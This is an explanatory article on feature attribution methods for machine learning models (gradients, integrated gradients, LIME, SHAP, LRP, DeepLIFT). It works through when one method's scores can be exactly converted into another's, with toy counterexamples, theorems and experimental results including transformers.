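# Converting one feature attribution method's explanations into another's

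## Feature attributions and what it means to convert them

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each feature a score for its part in that prediction. A feature is one piece of the model's input, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence or an entry in a patient's record. The list of scores is called an attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation of one patient's prediction lists a few symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count toward flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can use the list to decide whether the prediction rests on sensible evidence.

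Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. A translator is a function that takes the scores from one method, the source, and returns the scores that another method, the target, would have given. It may be a formula or a trained model, and it may also use the input, the reference point for the comparison, or the model being explained. Whether an exact translator can exist depends on what the two methods measure.

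### Six common methods

Let $f$ be a model that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number, such as the probability of flu. Several methods need a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For an image, the baseline is often a black picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies using a baseline on the grounds that people blame a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Some methods use a distribution of inputs as the baseline, such as the training data.

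The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly away from its present value:

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to explain image classifiers. They reasoned that even a very nonlinear network behaves roughly like a linear model close to a given image, and that the gradient gives that model's weights.

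Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the intuition that a feature should count only if small changes in it matter and it is active in the example.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance the feature has traveled:

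$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i\big(p(t)\big) \, dt, \qquad p(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $p(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and $g_i(p(t))$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point.

Occlusion removes a feature and records the drop in the output:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Occlusion goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across images and watched the classifier's output. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply.

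LIME, from the flu paper, switches many random combinations of features off, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The fitted coefficients $\beta_i$ are the scores:

$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( f(x_z) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i \Big)^2$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, $x_z$ is the resulting input, and the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for inputs closer to the original. The full method adds a penalty that keeps the explanation short.

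Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features enter one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives its average effect on the output at the moment of entry:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The sum runs over all sets $S$ of features that leave out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The simplest way to compute $v(S)$ is to set the absent features to their baseline values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for the version in which $v(S)$ is the expected output given the features in $S$. In practice they often approximate that expectation by treating the features as independent.

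Gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients belong to the gradient family, along with methods that use a modified backward pass through the network. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values belong to the perturbation family. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether they need access to the model's internals or only to its inputs and outputs. This division is a little arbitrary. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put LIME in a third group of linear approximations, though they add that it also works by perturbing the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, instead sort methods by whether they look only near the input or also at a baseline that may be far away. This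 puts gradients and LIME in one group and integrated gradients and SHAP in the other. Sorting by this criterion looks more promising for conversion, since access to the model's internals determines how one computes a score but has little to do with what the score means.

### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the main difference in meaning with an investment example. The linear model $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. The person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Of the predicted 115,000 dollars, however, the first investment accounts for 105,000 and the second for 10,000. These opposite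 rankings are both correct because the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes with a feature at the given input, while the dollar amounts measure contribution, which is how much of the difference between the output and its value at the baseline (zero invested) is due to each feature.

Contributions of this kind add up. The general property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

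When the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values always satisfy completeness. Gradients generally do not, and gradient × input and occlusion do only in special cases, such as a linear model with a zero baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show how badly the gradient can measure contribution with the one-feature model $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient × input are both 0, although the feature is responsible for the whole rise from the baseline at $x = 0$, while integrated gradients returns 1.

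### Why convert, and how exactly

One motive for converting attributions is to compare models. If one team reports SHAP values for its model and another reports gradients, a reader cannot tell whether differences between the reports come from the models or only from the methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their underlying choices, such as the baseline. A good translator would express both reports in terms of the same method.

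Explanations are also stored for reuse. *Thermostat* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021) provides more than 200,000 precomputed explanations of language models, which took over 10,000 GPU hours to produce. Anyone who wants explanations from a method that such a collection lacks has to convert the existing ones or compute new ones.

Attribution methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, which makes it appealing to compute a quick attribution and convert it into a slow one. A gradient takes one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, by its inventors' estimate. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for each of the $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which is over a million subsets at 20 features. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible for more than 20 features.

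Conversions vary in strength. The strongest kind is an exact formula that holds for every prediction by models in a stated class. A trivial example is multiplying the gradient by the input to get gradient × input.

An equality that holds only in expectation or in a limit is weaker. Adding the features in a single random order and recording what each one contributes gives a noisy result whose expected value is the Shapley value. LIME has an equality that holds in a limit. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) studies the image version, which switches whole patches of pixels on and off, and proves that its scores settle around fixed values as the number of sampled images grows. For a linear model, with black as the replacement color, a patch's limiting score is the sum over its pixels of coefficient times pixel value, which is gradient × input added up over the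 patch. An actual LIME run, with 1,000 samples by default, only approximates this. The theorem is little help in bounding the error, because the number of samples it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of patches.

The last kind of conversion is a trained approximation, a model that learns from examples to predict target scores from source scores. Its accuracy can only be determined by testing. A trained model can also produce attributions without starting from another method's scores. Zhang and colleagues describe masking models that, after one round of training, produce attributions for new inputs in a single forward pass.

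### When an exact translator exists

Call a model together with an input a case. For each case $c$, let $s(c)$ be the source attribution, $k(c)$ the side information and $t(c)$ the target attribution. An exact translator is a function $T$ with $T(s(c), k(c)) = t(c)$ for every case in the class of interest. Such a function exists if and only if

$$s(c) = s(c') \ \text{and} \ k(c) = k(c') \quad \Longrightarrow \quad t(c) = t(c')$$

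A translator is a function and returns one value for each set of arguments, so none can exist if two cases have the same source and side information but different targets. If no such pair exists, a lookup table can serve as the translator. The condition therefore determines whether a translator exists, but finding one may still be infeasible because the table may be too hard to build or learn.

A single pair of functions can prove a conversion impossible if the two have the same source attributions but different target attributions at the same input. For example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ show that gradients cannot always be converted into Shapley values. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The gradient of the sum is (1, 1) everywhere, and the gradient of the product is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is also (1, 1) at this input. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when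 the features are switched on one at a time, taken over every order. In the sum, each feature always adds 1, so the values are (1, 1). In the product, the first feature switched on adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so the values are (0.5, 0.5). A translator that receives only the gradient and the input gets the same information for both functions, so it cannot return the correct Shapley values for both.

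The other methods divide in an instructive way on the same pair:

| Method | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| LIME, equal weights on all four on/off patterns | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For this pair, occlusion scores cannot be converted into Shapley values, even though both are perturbation methods. The gradient cannot be converted into integrated gradients either, though these two also share a family. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree despite belonging to different families. The methods differ in how they handle an interaction, an effect that needs both features at once. Occlusion gives the full effect of the product to each feature, so its scores add up to 2 when the output rose by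 only 1. LIME can match either occlusion or Shapley values. If the pattern with both features off gets almost no weight, LIME's scores for the product move toward occlusion's (1, 1).

Adding the output at the input as side information still does not make the conversion possible. It distinguishes the sum from the product, since the output is 2 for the sum and 1 for the product, but it does not distinguish the product from $x_1 + x_2^2 - x_2$. Both of these functions have output 1 at (1, 1), output 0 at the baseline and gradient (1, 1), but the Shapley values of $x_1 + x_2^2 - x_2$ are (1, 0), which differ from the product's.

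Even within a single method, explanations computed with one baseline cannot always be converted into explanations computed with another. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) and get (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only $x_2$ changes along the second path. The function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ has the same scores from (0, 0) but gets (0, 0.5) from (1, 0), so the scores for the first baseline do not determine the scores for the second.

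These are toy functions, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and that treats each feature of an interaction-free model separately, including integrated gradients and SHAP. For any behavior along one feature near the input and any score for that feature, some model has both. The theorem requires a baseline that extends outside that neighborhood and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of moderate-size neural networks does. They illustrate it with one-dimensional models at the input 0.1 and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two models that are identical within 0.2 of the input can have SHAP values of 0 and 1. Since the gradient depends only on the immediate neighborhood, it does not constrain the SHAP value. The SHAP value does not determine the gradient either,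 because models with different slopes at the input can have the same SHAP value.

A theorem about what can happen in a large class of models does not rule out a translator that does well on the models people actually train. But there is less scope for one than might be expected, because the attribution and the slope can disagree even for very simple functions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at 1. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete attribution of this kind differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

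### What side information buys

Linear models show most clearly what the input and the baseline add. If $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every input. In the investment example, a second person with 1,000 dollars in the first investment and 100,000 in the second has the same gradient as the first person, (1.05, 10). Gradient × input is (105,000, 10,000) for the first person and (1,050, 1,000,000) for the second. The gradient alone is not enough to tell which of these attributions belongs to which person, but given the invested amounts as side information, we can multiply the gradient by them to get each person's gradient × input.

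Converting the same gradient into SHAP values takes one more ingredient. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features the SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = w_i \, (x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

so the translator also needs each feature's average over the baseline distribution. If the average person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment, the first person's SHAP value for it is 0, while gradient × input remains 105,000. Both numbers are contributions. They differ because one compares with investing nothing and the other with investing the usual amount.

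In the extreme case, the side information could include the model itself. An exact translator then exists for any pair of deterministic methods, because it can compute the target explanation from scratch without using the source. Judging a claim of successful conversion therefore requires knowing what else the translator received and whether using it took less computation than running the target method directly.

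### Conversions that run one way

Some translators have no inverse. Converting the gradient to gradient × input requires only multiplying by the input, and converting back requires dividing by it. Where $x_i = 0$, as at a black pixel, the product is 0 whatever the gradient was, so the gradient can't be recovered.

Discarding signs has the same effect on a larger scale. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient, and for color images they keep only the largest magnitude among a pixel's color channels. A pixel with gradients 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 in red, green and blue becomes 0.9. Anyone with the signed gradient can compute the saliency map exactly, but someone with only the map can't tell which channel the 0.9 came from or whether brightening that channel would raise or lower the output. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison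 because absolute values hide the difference between evidence for a prediction and evidence against it, such as the absence of fatigue in the flu example.

Adding scores up also loses information. Pixel scores can be summed to give a patch score, but they can't be recovered from the patch score alone.

The order of operations can make conversion impossible in either direction. SmoothGrad is a gradient method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Suppose a feature's gradient is +1 on half of the noisy copies and −1 on the other half. Its signed average is 0 and its average magnitude is 1. A feature with gradient 0 on every copy also has a signed average of 0, but its average magnitude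 is 0. A feature with gradient +1 on every copy also has an average magnitude of 1, but its signed average is 1. Neither version of SmoothGrad can therefore be computed from the other.

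## Conversions among gradient and backpropagation methods

Gradient × input multiplies a slope by a feature's value, and integrated gradients multiplies a slope by the feature's distance from the baseline. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, which replace the ordinary gradient calculation with their own backward rules, have the same form. In some networks the slopes are equal, so the explanations need no conversion. However, the conditions for this are strict, and a single constant inside the network can violate them.

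### The backward rules of ε-LRP and DeepLIFT

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Neuron $j$ multiplies the values $a_i$ from the layer below by weights $w_{ij}$, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function $\sigma$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(z_j)$$

A common activation function is ReLU, which returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

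Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its amount, called its relevance $R_j$, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to $z_j$. The version called ε-LRP uses the rule

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Since $z_j$ includes the bias, the bias takes a share as well, and that share never reaches the input features.

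A small network from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the steps:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1), the two inner neurons have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. ε-LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The inner neurons contributed 2 and −1 to the output, so they receive relevances of 2 and −1. The first neuron's sum of 2 consists of 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from the bias, so $x_1$ receives 3/2 of the neuron's relevance of 2, or 3, and the bias receives −1. The second neuron passes its relevance of −1 to $x_2$. The resulting scores, (3, −1), add up to 2 rather than 1 because the bias received the remaining −1.

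DeepLIFT, here always with its Rescale rule, distributes a difference from the baseline. It first runs the network on the baseline and records each neuron's values there, $a'_i$ and $z'_j$. It then starts from $f(x) - f(x')$ and applies

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i - a'_i)\, w_{ij}}{z_j - z'_j} \, R_j$$

Biases cancel out of the differences, so they receive no share. In the example with baseline (0, 0), the first inner neuron goes from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the neurons again receive 2 and −1. This time $x_1$ gets the whole 2, because nothing else changed the first neuron's sum. The input scores are (2, −1), which add up to the output's change of 1.

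### When the rules give the same scores

Ancona and colleagues showed that both rules amount to ordinary backpropagation with one replacement. Backpropagation finds the slope from a feature to the output by following every path through the network, multiplying the weights and the derivatives of the activation functions along each path, and adding up the products. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT substitute another factor for the derivative:

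| Method | Factor at each activation | Slope multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| ε-LRP | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(z'))/(z - z')$ | $x_i - x'_i$ |

This holds if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to neglect and no part of the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

ε-LRP equals gradient × input if every activation function is ReLU. For positive $z$, both $\sigma(z)/z$ and the derivative are 1, and for negative $z$ both are 0. The network may have biases, and neither method takes a baseline. In the example, the gradient at (3, 1) is (1, −1), so gradient × input is (3, −1), as ε-LRP found. Sarpong and Commey state this equality only for networks without biases, but that restriction is unnecessary when the bias takes its share in the denominator as above.

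ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT under different conditions. The baseline must be zero, the network must have no biases, and the activation function must satisfy $\sigma(0) = 0$, as ReLU and tanh do. Every $z'$ is then 0, and DeepLIFT's factor becomes $\sigma(z)/z$. The example has a bias, and the two methods disagree about $x_1$. With tanh the two agree, but gradient × input can be far from both. At $z = 2$ their shared factor is 0.48, while the derivative is 0.07.

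Activation functions that do not pass through the origin cause worse problems. The sigmoid function is 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ε-LRP factor is about 50, while the derivative is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful attributions with sigmoid or with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU that also does not pass through the origin. The scores were concentrated on a few features.

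There is no comparable theorem for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT multiplies factors that are each the average derivative of one activation function between its baseline and actual values, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network. A product of averages generally differs from the average of the products. The first inner neuron switches on a third of the way along the straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and the output neuron switches on halfway. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_1$ an average slope of 1/2 and returns (1.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT averages the neurons separately, gets 2/3 for the inner neuron and 1 for the output neuron, and returns (2, −1).

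Sarpong and Commey write that the two methods coincide in the limit of small steps from the baseline. But in that limit both reduce to the gradient times the step, so the result is of little use when the baseline is far from the input, as a black image is.

DeepLIFT also depends on how the network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues move the bias in the example to the output neuron:

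$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

This network has the same output as the original for every input, but its DeepLIFT scores are (1.5, −0.5) instead of (2, −1). So no translator can produce DeepLIFT scores from integrated gradients without information about the network's internals, even with unlimited queries to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP can also give different scores for networks with identical outputs. Whether it does depends on how biases are treated, since the ε-rule above gives (3, −1) for both networks.

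### Integrated gradients in homogeneous networks

Integrated gradients reduces to a single gradient if the output scales regularly with the input. Suppose that $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$ for every $t > 0$, which makes $f$ homogeneous of degree $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$t \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx) = t^k \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

so the gradient at $tx$ is $t^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$. With a zero baseline, the path consists of exactly these points $tx$, and the integral is easy:

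$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 t^{k-1} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \, dt = \frac{1}{k} \, x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this for $k \geq 1$. This is why $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 x_2$ had the same gradient × input in the earlier comparison but different integrated gradients. The sum has degree 1 and the product has degree 2, so the product's integrated gradients are half its gradient × input. Adding $k$ to the side information makes the conversion possible.

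A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every $z_j$ by the same number and switches no neuron on or off. Hesse and colleagues show that convolutions, skip connections, average pooling, max pooling and leaky ReLU all preserve this property, as long as the output being explained is the logit, the score for a class before the network turns scores into probabilities. In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, gradient × input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same attributions. Deleting the −1 from the example makes all four return (3, −1), which now adds up to the output of 2.

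Homogeneity is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. The linear model $wx + b$ is not homogeneous, yet both methods return $wx$. Biases break the equality by shifting the points at which neurons switch on.

In ordinary image classifiers the damage is large. Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, once with biases and once without. They then measured the mean relative difference between gradient × input and integrated gradients:

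| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small differences in the bias-free networks come from the numerical approximation of the integral, which took about 128 gradient evaluations to converge. Gradient × input gives the exact answer with one evaluation. Omitting biases causes a modest loss of accuracy, at most about 1.4 percentage points, but the modeler has to accept it before training. The formula doesn't apply to stored gradients from a network with biases.

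### Saturation and the missing path

The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the earlier example of an output that levels off, is a ReLU network with one hidden neuron and two biases. At $x = 2$ the hidden neuron is off, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0. ε-LRP also returns 0, because it assigns all the relevance to the output neuron's bias.

DeepLIFT with baseline 0 compares the hidden neuron's values at the baseline and at the input. Its sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so the activation changes half as much as the sum. The weights before and after the neuron are both −1, so their product is 1 and the overall slope is 1/2. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 2 from baseline to input gives an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients gives the same attribution because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which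 averages to 1/2.

The gradient at $x = 2$ can't be used to find the slope between 0 and 1, where the output changed. The constant function $f(x) = 1$ has the same output and gradient at $x = 2$, but its integrated gradient is 0. With a single feature, also knowing the output at the baseline would be enough to compute the integrated gradient, because completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

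With two features, the gradient at the input and the outputs at the input and baseline do not determine the integrated gradients. Let $s$ be the saturating function and compare $s(x_1)$ with $s(x_2)$ at (2, 2). Both functions have output 1 at the input, output 0 at the baseline and gradient (0, 0) at the input, but their integrated gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A translator would need gradients from other points on the path, and collecting enough of them amounts to computing integrated gradients directly.

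### How far the methods coincided in experiments

Ancona and colleagues tested gradient × input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on image and text classifiers. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus activations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They also used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, Inception V3 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, and two classifiers of IMDB movie reviews.

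Their test zeroes $n$ randomly chosen features and compares the sum of those features' scores with the resulting drop in output. For each value of $n$, from a single feature up to about 80 percent of them, they drew 100 random subsets and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the output drops. They then averaged the correlation over about a thousand inputs per dataset. The test compares each method with the model rather than with other methods. Two methods with nearly identical correlations probably have similar scores, but the test does not guarantee it.

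DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave very similar results on most tasks, especially with simple models. Ancona and colleagues recommend DeepLIFT as a fast approximation. ε-LRP necessarily matched gradient × input in the ReLU networks, but it failed with sigmoid and softplus activations.

The two movie-review classifiers both reached 87.3 percent accuracy, but the methods all agreed on only one of them. In that one, a shallow fully connected network, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues prove that the correlation can be at its maximum for every $n$ only if the model is linear on the task, so the network was evidently just adding up evidence from individual words. The other classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that multiply one signal by another, where DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients.

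DeepLIFT cannot handle the multiplication. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT, computed as a modified gradient, gives scores of (1, 1), which sum to twice the actual rise, while integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25).

### Steps that lose information

Even when two methods use the same slope, later processing can make their scores differ. How much of the original scores one can recover often depends on whether the method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in the output. Suppose the scores are (3, −1) and someone publishes only the absolute values, (3, 1). If the method is complete and the output rose by 2, the first score must be positive and the second negative, because no other combination of signs adds up to 2. This soon becomes impractical with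 more features, because $d$ features allow $2^d$ combinations of signs and, after rounding, many of them fit about equally well. It also doesn't work for plain gradients, which have no known total.

Clipping negative scores to zero leaves (3, 0). The known total again gives back the −1, but only because a single score is missing. If clipping removed several scores, the total gives only their sum. Rescaling a heatmap so that its largest value is 1 loses less information. For a complete method, multiplying all the scores by the number that restores the total undoes the rescaling, unless the total is zero.

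Some methods clip contributions during the backward pass, and completeness is not enough to recover what was clipped. The αβ-rule of LRP treats positive and negative contributions separately, and with α = 1 and β = 0 it sends relevance only to the positive ones. If a neuron has relevance 2, the rule assigns its inputs (2, 0) whether they contributed 3 and −1 or 4 and −2. The scores sum to 2 in both cases, as completeness requires, but the negative contributions cannot be recovered from them. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the unified formula of Ancona and colleagues leaves out the αβ-rule. It derives both gradients and αβ-LRP for ReLU networks from two-player games played backward through the network. This common framework does not make one method's scores recoverable from the other's.

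Color images require another step, which is to combine the scores of a pixel's three color channels. Ancona and colleagues summed them. The average is a third of the sum, so either can be calculated from the other. Neither can be converted to the largest magnitude, which saliency maps conventionally use. The earlier pixel with channel scores of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 has the same sum as one with −0.3, 0 and 0, but their largest magnitudes are 0.9 and 0.3.

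Grad-CAM, a popular method for image networks, averages the gradient over all positions of each feature map in the last convolutional layer, weights the map by that average, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero. A map with gradient +1 at one position and −1 at another gets a weight of 0, however much each position mattered. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that multiplies each map by its gradient position by position, which avoids this loss. One can compute Grad-CAM from the full gradients and feature maps but cannot recover them from its output.

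Attribution scores can be converted to a new baseline for some methods but not others. Gradient × input implicitly uses zero as the baseline, and what zero represents depends on how the data is scaled. Ancona and colleagues scaled MNIST pixels from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so zero was a middle gray. On a scale from 0 to 1, zero would be the background. If $u$ is a pixel's value on the first scale, multiplying its score by $(u + 1)/u$ gives the score on the second. The formula fails only at $u = 0$, where the original score is zero and the gradient can't be recovered from it.

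Integrated gradients has no such formula, as the earlier product example showed, even when the gradient and the output are also known. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (2, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the scores from (2, −1) to (1, 0). The linear function $x_1 - x_2$ has the same gradient, output and original scores at that input, but its scores change to (2, 0). The results differ because the path from the input to the new baseline no longer runs through the origin and crosses a point where the ReLU switches off.

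### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, violate the conditions in several places. Their attention layers replace each token, a word or piece of a word, with a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. The weights also depend on the input, so these layers multiply two input-dependent quantities. Normalization layers divide by a standard deviation that depends on the input. The usual activation functions also break the equality of ε-LRP and gradient × input. For GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ is 0.84 at $z = 1$, while the derivative is 1.08.

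Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what happens to the total of gradient × input as it passes back through each layer. In LayerNorm, the standard normalization layer, only a fraction of the total survives:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the layer's input and output, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about a thousandth of a percent of the total remains, because doubling the input of a normalization layer hardly changes its output. Apart from $\epsilon$, the layer is homogeneous of degree 0, so the formula for integrated gradients would require dividing by zero. Along a path from a zero input, the layer's output changes almost entirely near the start, as in an extreme case of saturation.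 Attention also fails to preserve the total, by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token vectors.

To make the scores add up to the model's output, Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass, which makes the attention and normalization layers linear. Running gradient × input on the altered network then gives LRP scores. On a sentiment classifier and an image model, the sums of these scores nearly matched the output, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small gaps to biases. On the image model, the sums from plain gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

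Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that this approach reproduces all the LRP rules in use for transformers, including those of a newer variant called AttnLRP. The variants differ mainly in how they assign relevance to the factors of a product. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, plain gradient × input assigns 2 to each factor. The LRP of Ali and colleagues assigns 0 to the weight and 2 to the value, and AttnLRP assigns 1 to each. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give the same even split for a product on its own.

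It would be a mistake to conclude from these proofs that LRP and gradient × input are interchangeable in transformers. The equality is with a modified gradient, and computing that takes the model and a new backward pass. Arras and colleagues also ran the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The subject of the sentence determines the right choice, so they checked how often it was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

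| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

On GPT-2 small, gradient × input did no better than chance, while LRP found the subject in almost three quarters of the sentences, so their scores cannot have been close. Even LRP and AttnLRP differ noticeably on the Llama model, although both are backward rules designed to divide up the same logit.

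Later work routinely uses the modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models and describes the result as equivalent to ε-LRP up to a rescaling of each layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to score a language model's internal components, halving the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals in its gated layers. *Playing the Network Backward* found that restoring the full gradient in an image transformer's attention blocks lowered a measure of how well the scores locate the object, from 0.711 to 0.624.

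An incomplete set of LRP rules can produce wrong relevance totals without visibly damaging the heatmap. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers that shrink the image grid in stages, for which no one had published a full set of LRP rules. Across five networks, using plain gradients where a rule was missing made the relevance collapse to exactly zero deep in the network or grow to several times its proper size. The heatmaps still located the objects well, which is possible because localization depends on which pixels score highest, not on whether the scores add up to the right total. *HiLRP* restores the totals with rules for four basic types of operation, but it doesn't cover some architectures, such as MobileViT.

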